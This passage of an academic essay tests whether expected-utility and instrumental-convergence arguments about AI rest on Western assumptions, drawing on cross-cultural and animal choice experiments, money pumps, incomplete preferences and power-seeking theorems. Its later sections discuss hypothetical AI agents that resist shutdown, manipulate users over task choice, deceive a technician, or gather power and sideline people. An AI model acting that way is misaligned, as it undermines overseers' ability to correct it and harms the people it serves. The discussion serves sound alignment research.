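The best-known experiments outside universities tested self-interest, which the expected-utility axioms do not require. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Two players who each cared only about their own money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer.

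According to Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, students instead offer between 40% and 45% on average and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income hardly changes the results. These findings left open whether people everywhere would share like this or whether students resemble one another.

Twelve field researchers took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in twelve countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) first reported the results. Players usually did not know who the other player was, and the sum they divided was worth a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The table lists some of the groups.

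| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

No society behaved as the selfish model predicts. Hadza proposers came closest, because their offers were near the amount that would have earned them the most given how often responders refused. But Hadza responders often turned down money, which a selfish player would never do.

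The players seem to have treated the game like something familiar. Aché hunters often leave their kill at the edge of camp and say the hunt went badly, and others then find the meat and share it. Almost all Aché proposers offered more than 40%. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and the Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as low ones. In another game, players decided how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increased and divided equally among them. The Orma named it after *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of contributing to village projects such as schools, and gave 58% of their money, while the Machiguenga, who rarely cooperate beyond the family, gave 22%.

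Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and by how much they gained from working together. These two rankings explained 68% of the variation in average offers. The figure is rough, because the researchers made the rankings themselves and compared fewer than twenty groups. Still, offers were higher where people traded more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if markets made people selfish.

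Low offers are not clear evidence of selfishness. In an article on the website Evonomics, Henrich suggests that people who keep most of the money from an unknown partner may be favouring their family and friends. He also reports that he eventually found *homo economicus* behaviour in chimpanzees, which do not refuse low offers.

### What generosity refutes

The results refute the assumption that people care only about their own money, but not utility maximization, because a utility function can include other people's shares. Klaus Schmidt and Ernst Fehr, one of Henrich's co-authors, had proposed such a function in 1999. It starts with a player's own money and subtracts an amount for each coin by which the other player is ahead, and another, usually smaller, amount for each coin by which the other player is behind.

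Players can maximize utility without being selfish. Suppose a proposer is dividing ten coins and loses 0.6 units of utility for each coin they have more than the responder. Keeping everything gives the proposer 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, while an equal split gives 5, so the proposer prefers to share equally. Suppose the responder loses 0.5 units for each coin they have fewer than the proposer. An offer of two coins leaves the responder six behind, with a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Refusing gives 0, so the responder refuses. An offer of three gives 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder accepts.

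A generous offer might also come from fear that the other player will refuse it. The dictator game removes this motive because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. Every Tsimané player gave something, and the average gift was 32%, so fear of refusal can't be the whole explanation.

Fehr and Schmidt's function does not explain why the Au turned down offers of more than half the money. To explain that, it would need another term for the debt that a gift creates. Graeber complained about this flexibility, which lets one keep adding terms until the function fits. A better test is whether each person's generous choices are consistent with one another. James Andreoni and John Miller ran this test with American students in 2002 by varying how much each token was worth to the giver and to the receiver. The students' generosity responded to its price, as demand for ordinary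 goods does, and about nine in ten students made choices that some utility function could represent.

Henrich and colleagues conclude that economists can keep the rational-actor framework but should drop two assumptions that usually come with it, that people are self-interested and that their preferences are given rather than shaped by social and economic life. Dropping the second concedes a good deal to substantivists such as Polanyi, who was right that institutions affect what people want, even if economists can model how people then pursue it. Smart and colleagues cite more general anthropological criticism of rational choice against expected-utility models of AI. Anyone who does this, or who cites the fieldwork for the same purpose, therefore has to say which assumption it contradicts.

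### Consistent choices in Tanzania and America

In *The development gap in economic rationality of future elites*, Cappelen, Kariv and colleagues (2023) compared how consistently students at leading universities in the United States and Tanzania make choices. In the kind of test Kariv helped develop, a student repeatedly divides money between two accounts, only one of which will pay out, at different exchange rates. The researchers can then check whether the student's choices contradict one another.

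The researchers also checked whether the students avoided gambles that were plainly worse than another on offer. If both accounts are equally likely to pay, for example, it is a mistake to aim for the larger payout from the account with the worse exchange rate, because swapping the two amounts would cost less and give the same chance of each payout. Third, the researchers tested whether each student's choices fitted expected utility, which is a stricter requirement than fitting some utility function.

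Most of the American and Tanzanian students made choices that were generally consistent with maximizing a utility function, but the American students scored substantially higher. *Is there a development gap in rationality?* (2014), an earlier working paper on students from the two countries, had reported very small differences or none. The published result deserves more weight, and it gives some support to the view that the model fits Americans better. But the gap was much smaller than on a standard, unpaid test of cognitive ability, and familiarity with tests and graphs could explain part of either gap. The Tanzanian students were also among the most educated people in their country, so their choices are weak evidence of how a farmer or a herder would choose.

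*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with the Hadza of northern Tanzania that gave a different result. The experiment tested for a well-known inconsistency, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In the classic version, experimenters give each student either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About half the students should get the item they like less and trade it, but about 90% keep what they have.

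The Hadza are hunter-gatherers who move camp every few weeks and share nearly all their food. If someone has two knives, others will soon demand one. Some camps are near a village on the safari route, where ten to twenty cars of tourists came each week in 2010, and the Hadza there sell bows and arrows. Other camps are so remote that finding them can take days. Apicella and colleagues gave each of 91 adults from both areas a packet of biscuits and later a lighter, and each time offered to exchange the item for a similar one.

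People in the remote camps traded 53% of the time, almost exactly the rate economists consider rational, but those in the camps near the village traded only 25% of the time. People who are attached to their possessions might have moved towards the village, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, since only 3.8% of the social ties the researchers examined linked the eastern and western camps. Apicella and colleagues can't say which part of the contact with outsiders made the difference. It might have been trade, new goods, paid work or watching how tourists behave.

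In this experiment, the remote Hadza, who had the least exposure to markets, came closest to choosing as standard theory predicts. They traded about half the time, showing no special attachment to what they had just received. This is a problem for the view that consistency is a habit of market societies. But people who didn't care which lighter they had, and decided at random, would also trade half the time, so the experiment does not show that the remote Hadza's preferences were consistent in general.

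### Monkeys with a budget

Even monkeys can meet a simple standard of consistency. *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006) describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys learned to exchange metal discs for food. Three monkeys received twelve discs at a time to spend on apples or on another food they liked about equally, either grapes or gelatin. The experimenters then halved the price of apples and cut the budget to nine or ten discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had been buying. A consistent buyer should not buy fewer apples after this change.

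All three monkeys passed. Two of them shifted their spending towards apples, one from 47% of its discs to 69% and the other from 42% to 64%. The third spent about half its discs on apples whatever the price, but still passed because the same number of discs now bought more apples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a monkey that ignored prices altogether could do this, and that many kinds of random choice would satisfy the axiom in a test with one price change. In earlier experiments, rats and pigeons also mostly passed tests of this kind.

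The monkeys did less well when the experimenters changed how they presented the food. Five monkeys chose between two experimenters who each gave one or two pieces of apple with equal probability. One showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the first experimenter 71% of the time, although the gambles were identical. When both experimenters always gave one piece but one of them first showed two, the monkeys chose the other 79% of the time. They seemed to dislike losing a piece even though they had only seen it.

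Many people share an aversion to losses. Chen and colleagues found the same bias in monkeys trained to use tokens, and suggest that it may be older than the human species. But remote Hadza hunter-gatherers do not seem to show it. Apicella and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings. The token training may itself have produced the bias in the monkeys, or the bias may be ancient and something in hunter-gatherer life may suppress it.

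The capuchin results count against one version of the content claim. If a monkey can pass a basic test of consistent choice, passing can't depend on a Western idea of the person. But passing is weak evidence that an agent resembles the kind described in arguments about AI, which plans far ahead and estimates the probability of each outcome.

### Independence fails in the West too

Expected utility's most distinctive requirement is the independence axiom, under which adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options should not change which one a person prefers. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a set of choices in which most people's intuitions conflict with this axiom. In one choice, 80% of their participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. In another, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

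Each option in the second choice is a one-in-four chance of getting the matching option from the first choice, and otherwise nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference means that the utility of 3,000 is more than 0.8 times the utility of 4,000. The second means that 0.2 times the utility of 4,000 is more than 0.25 times the utility of 3,000. Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives 0.8 times the utility of 4,000 as more than the utility of 3,000. This contradicts the first preference, so no utility function can produce both answers, however much or little a person values money.

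Kahneman and Tversky explained such patterns with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and do not weigh probabilities evenly. An increase from a high probability to certainty, for instance, matters more to them than an equal increase in the middle of the scale.

In 2020 an international team put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Of the 13 comparisons between questions that supported prospect theory, 12 gave the same result in the combined data, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The comparison between 3,000 and 4,000 gave the same result in all 19 countries. Across the 13 comparisons, an average of about 47% of people gave pairs of answers that fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, while about 44% gave pairs that fitted both.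 Most of the countries were European and none was African, so the replication is better evidence about the West than about the world as a whole. That evidence is useful for assessing the charge of cultural bias, because it shows that expected utility misdescribes many of the people whose culture it supposedly expresses.

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, covered a wider range of countries, with real money at stake. They gave 2,939 students in 30 countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Cambodia and Peru, lists of choices between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched from one to the other showed what the gamble was worth to that student. From 28 gambles per student, l'Haridon and Vieider estimated how people turn a stated probability p into a decision weight w(p), using the formula

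w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability, as expected utility requires. A lower α means people respond less to changes in the middle of the probability scale and more to changes near 0 and 1. A higher β means people are more pessimistic about gains. Across all the students, α was about 0.60 for gains and β about 0.91. With these values, a one-in-eight chance of winning counts as about 24% and a seven-in-eight chance as about 76%, so the students overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones.

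For gains, α was below 0.9 in every country, so people departed from expected utility everywhere. The departures were somewhat larger in poorer countries, where α was lower and answers were less regular. But students in the United States also weighted probabilities nonlinearly in the same way, so rich and poor countries differ only in degree.

The countries differed more in how willing students were to take risks. Students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Peru were among the most willing, and students in Germany, Australia and the United States among the least. This need not contradict Scott's account of poor farmers avoiding risk, because a farmer whose harvest fails may go hungry, while a student who loses a twenty-euro bet will still have enough to eat. The comparison does show that one should not generalise from Scott's farmers to everyone in a poor country.

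A newer international comparison studied values that people learn from experience, much as a reinforcement learner does. An early version was titled *Outcome context dependence is not WEIRD*, after the acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The published version (2024) covers 561 people in 11 countries. Participants learned by trial and error which of two options paid more, in several separate pairs, and later chose between options from different pairs. In every country, people tended to overvalue the better option from a low-paying pair, even when the alternative, from a high-paying pair, paid more. They had learned how each option compared with the other in its pair rather than what it was worth. This inconsistency was stable across countries, while attitudes to risk in gambles that were described to them varied.

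### From people to machines

None of these experiments can show whether an AI system will fit the expected-utility model; only tests on the system itself can settle that. Evolution and upbringing shaped the people and monkeys, while engineers shape AI systems with different methods and for different purposes. A trained system could be more consistent than any student, or it could pick up people's inconsistencies from their writing.

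L'Haridon and Vieider found that people in all 30 countries they studied departed from expected utility, yet people in those countries plan careers, store food and lock their doors. An agent therefore doesn't have to satisfy the independence axiom to protect itself and gather resources. This is evidence against the dependence claim, at least the version in which the prediction of convergence holds only for agents that obey the axioms.

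Evolution probably gave people a direct wish to stay alive, so their efforts to survive do not show that they reasoned from some other goal to survival as a means. Better examples are things that people protect only because they are useful. A farmer mends a plough because next year's crop depends on it, not because of an evolved wish to preserve ploughs. A machine could treat its own hardware in the same way.

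Human societies are also a poor guide to whether machines would go on acquiring resources without limit. The hunters Sahlins described stopped when they had enough, but they had to carry their property, and their meat would rot. A program that can store money or computing power faces much weaker limits. The hunters' restraint could carry over to a machine only if they stopped because they wanted no more, rather than only because more would have been a burden, and if someone built the machine with similarly limited wants.

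The ultimatum games raise a similar question about restraint towards others. According to Henrich and colleagues, many Hadza hunters look for ways to avoid sharing meat, and share because they fear gossip and exclusion. The Aché share just as widely without fear of punishment. A machine that did not depend on its neighbours would have no reason to fear exclusion, so it would have to share for reasons more like the Aché's.

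## Whether a relational agent can be given a utility function

A machine that shared as the Aché do could still be an expected-utility agent, because the axioms require neither self-interest nor a single chooser. To show that the model can't describe a relational agent, a critic therefore has to identify an axiom that such an agent would violate. Some relational commitments do conflict with the axioms.

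### Which axioms a relational ethic breaks

Naudé accounts for effects on other people by subtracting from the agent's utility a term for the harm its choice does to them. The term is hard to estimate, but including it does not change the axioms.

When the agent is a group, how it decides affects which axioms it satisfies. Suppose three families must choose between a well, a school and a road. One family ranks them in that order, another prefers school, road, well, and the third prefers road, well, school. By majority vote, the well beats the school, the school beats the road, and the road beats the well, which violates transitivity. If the families act only on preferences they all share, they avoid the cycle but cannot rank any two of the options as a group, which violates completeness. Mhlambi and Lewis both favour decisions by consensus, so the agents they have in mind probably have incomplete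 preferences.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives a test for telling such a lack of preference from indifference. If someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. They also cite experiments that found people's preferences to be incomplete, so gaps are not unique to relational traditions.

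Fairness conflicts with the independence axiom. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one sweet and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Independence implies that if she is indifferent between the two outcomes, she can't prefer a coin toss between them to either one. Suppose one child wins the toss. The other might argue that their mother should toss again, because she prefers tossing to giving the winner the sweet, but she would answer that the loser has already had a chance.

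She can satisfy the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Anna gets the sweet after a fair toss" is then a different and better outcome than "Anna gets the sweet because her mother picked her".

The economist Amartya Sen gave a similar example about manners. A polite guest who is offered a small and a medium slice of cake takes the small one. When a large slice is added, the guest takes the medium one. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices, but a ranking that also counts taking the largest slice on the plate as a bad outcome does.

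### Asking what we should do

An agent whose utility function includes other people's welfare still asks "what should I do?" Starting in the 1990s, the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed team reasoning, a formal model in which each person asks "what should we do?"

Suppose two friends lose each other in a market and can each wait at the fountain or the bus stop. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both choose the fountain, 1 if both choose the bus stop, and 0 if they miss each other. A friend who asks "what should I do?" has to guess where the other will go. If each expects the other at the bus stop, both go there, and neither could do better by changing plans alone. Standard game theory therefore doesn't rule out the bus stop. Making the friends less selfish wouldn't help, because they already want the same thing. A team reasoner looks for the best pair of actions, finds that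 it is for both to go to the fountain, and goes there.

Bacharach also dealt with partners who might not think this way. Suppose two neighbours share an irrigation canal. If both repair it, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one repairs it, that neighbour gets −2 and the other gets 3. Each does better by staying at home, whatever the other does. A team would care about the average payoff, which is 2 if both work, 1 if neither does and 0.5 if only one does. Let p be the probability that a given neighbour reasons as a member of the team, and assume that anyone who doesn't stays at home. If team reasoners repair the canal, the expected average payoff is

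2p² + 0.5 × 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 2p² − p + 1.

If everyone stays at home the average is 1, so team reasoners should repair the canal when p is more than one half.

This is an expected-utility calculation in which the options are plans for everyone and the utility belongs to the team. Sugden relies less on group utility. In his later work, team members look for arrangements that benefit each of them, and each needs some assurance that the others will do their part.

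Team reasoning supports the relational critics on one point, that thinking as a "we" is more than being kind to others. It also shows that a "we" can be represented mathematically, but it leaves open who decides what is best for the team. If a robot's team includes the villagers and they have agreed to switch it off, doing its part means going along with them. But a robot that works out the best plan for everyone by itself might conclude that they have made a mistake.

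### The price of a broken relationship

An agent that honours harmony instead of promoting it is harder to represent with a utility function. One can try by assigning negative utility to broken relationships.

Suppose a village's robot can stop a quarrel that would break two relationships, but only by revealing a family's secret and so breaking its own relationship with that family. If every broken relationship lowers the robot's utility by 1, the robot reveals the secret, because losing one relationship is better than losing two. To make it refuse, a designer can subtract 10 for each relationship the robot itself breaks and still subtract 1 for each of the others.

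This change isn't enough if the robot's choice affects its own later conduct. Suppose a memory fault will make the robot betray two families next week unless it deceives a technician today, and deceiving her would break its relationship with her. The penalty is 10 for deceiving her and 20 for betraying the two families, so the robot deceives her. An agent that honours relationships would not, so the designer has to set a higher penalty for a breach today than for a later one, for example 30.

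| Cost of a broken relationship | Cost of breaking one now | Cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whoever breaks it | 1 | 2 | Break it |
| 10 if the robot breaks it, otherwise 1 | 10 | 2 | Refuse |
| The same, but the robot would later break two itself | 10 | 20 | Break it |
| 30 if the robot breaks it today, 10 if it does so later | 30 | 20 | Refuse |

The last rule is flawed because which day counts as "today" keeps changing. Suppose that on Tuesday the robot will be able to break one relationship to avoid breaking two on Wednesday. On Monday it prefers that its Tuesday self do so, since that would count as a loss of 10 instead of 20. On Tuesday it prefers not to, since the breach would then count as a loss of 30. So on Monday the robot would pay a coin for a program that forces the breach, and on Tuesday it would pay another to delete the program, leaving it where it started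 but two coins poorer. The robot has a utility function each day but no single one for the whole week.

The designer can avoid this by including the robot's reason for a breach in the description of the outcome. If, on any day, a breach the robot commits to prevent other breaches lowers its utility by 30, and any other breach it commits lowers its utility by 10, the robot refuses on Tuesday and has no incentive on Monday to change that.

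All these penalties are finite, so the robot will commit a breach if enough is at stake. With penalties of 10 and 1, it would betray one family to save eleven relationships between other people. Some people would accept that, but a strict side constraint would forbid it however many relationships it would save. An agent that put avoiding breaches above everything else would violate continuity. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolute rules deal badly with risk. Almost anything the robot says might offend somebody, so a robot with such a rule would have to stay silent, and even silence might cause offence. With a penalty of 10, a 1% chance of a breach lowers expected utility by only 0.1, so the robot can still do its work.

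### Rewriting ethics as maximization

Philosophers call this kind of rewriting consequentializing. James Dreier argued in 1993 that it works for any plausible moral theory, provided that agents may rank outcomes differently. Douglas Portmore, who has defended the method at length, thinks it keeps the attractive idea in consequentialism, that bringing about the best available outcome can't be wrong, without requiring people to kill one person to save five.

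Campbell Brown set limits on the method in 2011. On his definition, a consequentialist theory must give everyone the same ranking of outcomes, always leave at least one right option, and give verdicts that fit a single ranking even when the available options change. The robot with penalties of 10 and 1 fails the first condition, because a second robot built the same way would assign the higher penalty to its own breaches. Honouring is therefore not consequentialist in Brown's sense. It can still fit expected-utility theory, which concerns one agent's preferences and doesn't require anyone else to share them.

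Tragic dilemmas are harder to represent with a utility function. In Sophocles' play, Antigone must either leave her brother unburied or defy the ruler of her city. If a tradition holds that she does wrong either way, no ranking can represent that judgment, because one of two ranked options is always at least as good as the other.

Critics of consequentializing usually object, as Graeber did to economists, that a function that can fit anything predicts nothing. This objection is weaker against a short rule fixed in advance. With weights of 10 and 1, the rule predicts that the robot will refuse to break one relationship to save nine others but will break one to save eleven, and an observer could find that it does neither.

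But the rule predicts the conduct of an agent that honours relationships. Giving the robot a utility function doesn't make it behave like a paperclip maximizer. A critic therefore can't say that the mathematics excludes relational agents, but having a utility function doesn't show that an agent is dangerous.

### The money pump

Omohundro's example of an agent that drives in circles between three cities is a coherence argument. Such arguments are meant to show that capable agents, whatever their ethics, will come to satisfy the axioms because they will avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

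Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a well-known defence, using the example of a hospital that is reluctant to put a price on life. Suppose the hospital spends a million dollars to save one patient but turns down two half-million-dollar treatments that would each save a patient. It could have saved two people for the same money. To avoid such waste, the hospital has to spend as though a life had a consistent price.

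The hospital argument seriously challenges the view that refusing to compare sacred things with money protects them. But it works because the hospital's budget has a single purpose, saving lives, so it doesn't show that a community must have an exchange rate between lives and ancestral land.

Defenders of expected utility need a money pump when the goods are of different kinds. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves the agent with less than it started with. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility. In these arguments, the agent must know in advance what decisions it will face, so that the loss doesn't result merely from surprise.

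The money pump against incomplete preferences, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, needs only three options. Suppose a village council owns a field and a cart (A-plus), which everyone prefers to the field alone (A). The council has no view on whether fishing rights (B) are better or worse than either. A trader offers the fishing rights for the field and cart, and the council agrees, since it has no preference against the swap. The trader then offers the field alone for the fishing rights. The council has no preference against this swap either, so it may agree again and end up losing the cart for nothing.

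This pump matters more than the others because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the council can avoid this pump, those arguments don't apply to it.

### Never taking less than one turned down

Thornley replies that the council can avoid this loss by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After trading away the field and cart, it may keep the fishing rights but may not accept the field alone. This policy prevents the council from losing the cart for nothing, and it doesn't require the council to prefer the fishing rights to the field, so the gap in its preferences remains.

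Thornley also argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose it did, and the council had to pass over the field for something even worse. By transitivity, this other option would also be worse than the field and cart, so every option at the later stage would be worse than what the council gave up. A council that looked ahead would not have made the first trade. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

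Not every cautious policy works as well. If the council trades only when every member prefers the result, it also stops the pump, but it can miss a better outcome. Suppose it starts with the field alone and could swap the field for the fishing rights, then the fishing rights for the field and cart. It refuses the first swap because not every member prefers the fishing rights, so it never gets the cart. A council that decides by consensus does better if its members agree on whole plans instead of voting on each step.

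Thornley argues more broadly that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose overall, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistaken belief that such a theorem exists to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who overlooked completeness.

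Many readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Shah, whose own argument against coherence is discussed below, replied with a small theorem about an agent that can state what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. The theorem shows that if nobody can pump money from such an agent, its preferences can't run in a circle. But an agent that can always name a price already has complete preferences, and Shah agreed that the theorem assumes this.

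Another objection is that in practice an agent rarely knows what offers are coming, so Thornley's assumptions may seldom hold. Thornley would blame any resulting loss on the agent's ignorance, but its designers would still have a reason to give it complete preferences. Critics also argue that an agent that remembers what it turned down may look more and more like one with complete preferences as its choices accumulate. This is plausible, but the resulting pattern would depend on the order in which offers arrived, so one couldn't predict it from the agent's intelligence.

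Yudkowsky objected that a rock also escapes every money pump, since it wants nothing. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't fit the theory and still avoids dominated strategies. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, and so as having complete preferences. He then described an arbitrarily powerful agent whose preferences have the same gaps as the council's. This shows that such an agent is logically possible, but Yudkowsky's question was closer to whether anyone will build one.

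In the online discussion *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a writer working on better coherence theorems accepts that none of the classic ones shows that a powerful agent must maximize expected utility in any meaningful sense. They assume other properties that a powerful agent might lack. For instance, it might produce enormous resources and use them wastefully. He also knows of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, as any real machine would be.

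### Coherence without goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that advanced machines might not pursue goals even if they satisfied the axioms. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes a utility function that values exactly those twitches, nobody can exploit it, and it doesn't gather resources. The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

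The twitching robot counts as a maximizer only if outcomes are whole histories. We can predict much more about what an agent will do if its utility function covers only snapshots of the world, such as how many paperclips exist at midnight. Some arguments about dangerous AI seem to rely on utility functions over snapshots.

A utility function that ranks only end states leaves out much of what matters in relational ethics. If a forged letter would reconcile two families as well as honest talk, an agent that values only the final state has no reason to prefer honesty. Relational critics therefore have good reason to reject the assumption that only end states matter. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't include that assumption, so critics can reject it without rejecting expected utility.

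Defenders reply that training will produce agents that care about results. If developers grade a system on what it achieves, they will mark it down for twitching or running in circles, and odd preferences over histories will disappear. This is convincing for twitches but less so for honesty, because developers can also grade how a system reached its result.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) takes the middle position that coherence pushes agents towards goals even if it doesn't guarantee that they will have them. Shah also thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but he says the reasons to expect this come from facts about developers and training and have to be argued for separately.

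The philosopher Adam Bales asked in 2023 whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report his argument that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can be burdensome and bring only limited benefits. For example, a machine that loses a few cents a year to a trader who exploits an inconsistency in its preferences might have to check millions of them against one another to find the problem. It could sensibly accept the loss instead. The case for fixing the inconsistency would be stronger if the losses were large or the machine had many rivals.

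Computation is a further obstacle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. Suppose someone values road networks that let a driver visit every town on a route no longer than a certain distance. Checking whether a network meets this condition means solving the travelling salesman problem, and no known method does so quickly for every large network. An agent with such preferences can either approximate the best choice or satisfy the axioms by maximizing something simpler than what it cares about.

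### Gaps between roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think incomplete preferences may be desirable in a machine. If people have not decided which of two careers or forms of society is better, a machine with a complete ranking might steer them towards the one it ranks higher. A machine with the same gaps in its preferences as its users would have no such ranking to act on.

They also see gaps as a way to keep a general assistant from manipulating the people who instruct it. If an assistant maximizes its total points, and can earn up to 10 for checking spelling but only up to 4 for preparing a tax return, it has a reason to talk its user out of the tax return. Being switched off is an extreme case, since the assistant then never earns points again. Making the score depend on the task doesn't help, because the assistant still compares points across tasks.

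Building on later work by Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose removing that comparison. For any fixed schedule of tasks, such as spelling until noon and taxes afterwards, the assistant would rank all the ways of carrying it out, but it would have no preference between schedules. It would then try to do each task well without any steady inclination to change which task it gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build this into systems at scale. An assistant with no preference between schedules might also interfere with one arbitrarily, so it would need a further rule against doing so.

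Such a rule could come from the assistant's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare a machine's tasks with the roles of a parent or a worker, which have different aims and obligations. They argue that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. An assistant's standards might include not pressing people to choose easier work. This resembles the relational view that obligations come from one's place among other people, though here the people concerned write the obligations and can revise them.

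Standards of this kind don't settle the mathematical question, since some can be written as weights in a utility function and others may require the agent to leave some options unranked. Like Mhlambi's account of harmony, they also raise a political difficulty, because someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and a company that sells assistants has an interest in keeping the group small.

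## What the theorems on power-seeking assume

The simplest argument for instrumental convergence is an analogy that doesn't rely on the expected-utility axioms or coherence arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make it in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book on superintelligence. Drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point, so we can predict that a car on a long journey will stop at a petrol station without knowing where it is going. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can likewise predict that a superintelligent machine will try to survive, gather resources and improve itself, even if we don't know its ultimate goals.

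They say these strategies help with almost any goal, and stress the "almost" because a machine that cared deeply about people is possible. They also expect the machine to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions, because such plans are more likely to succeed. Relational critics would probably dispute this prediction most, since people often succeed by leaving decisions to one another.

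The comparison depends on facts about cars and roads, and it fails for someone driving to the end of the street, who doesn't need a petrol station. "Almost any goal" therefore has a definite meaning only once we specify which goals are possible and how to count them. Several researchers have tried to do this mathematically.

### Measuring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known theorems of this kind. The theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent's situation in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Each state carries a reward, and later rewards are discounted at a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 is worth γ if it comes one step later and γ² if it comes two steps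 later. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

To find out what different goals have in common, Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed and vary the rewards. Each way of filling in the rewards is a different goal. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

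V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting in s could expect. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. E is the average over a range of goals. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings this back to 1.

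Power in this sense is an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from its current position. Money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, while someone who is tied up has little. Authority over others isn't part of the definition. A robot trusted with a village's keys has more power than one locked in a shed, even if it never gives an order. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally whether or when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

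### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Their main example has eight states. The agent starts between two rooms and can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return to the start. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in the upper or lower state indefinitely, or move between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in the upper state and must return to the lower one. If the agent shuts down, it stays in the shutdown state for ever.

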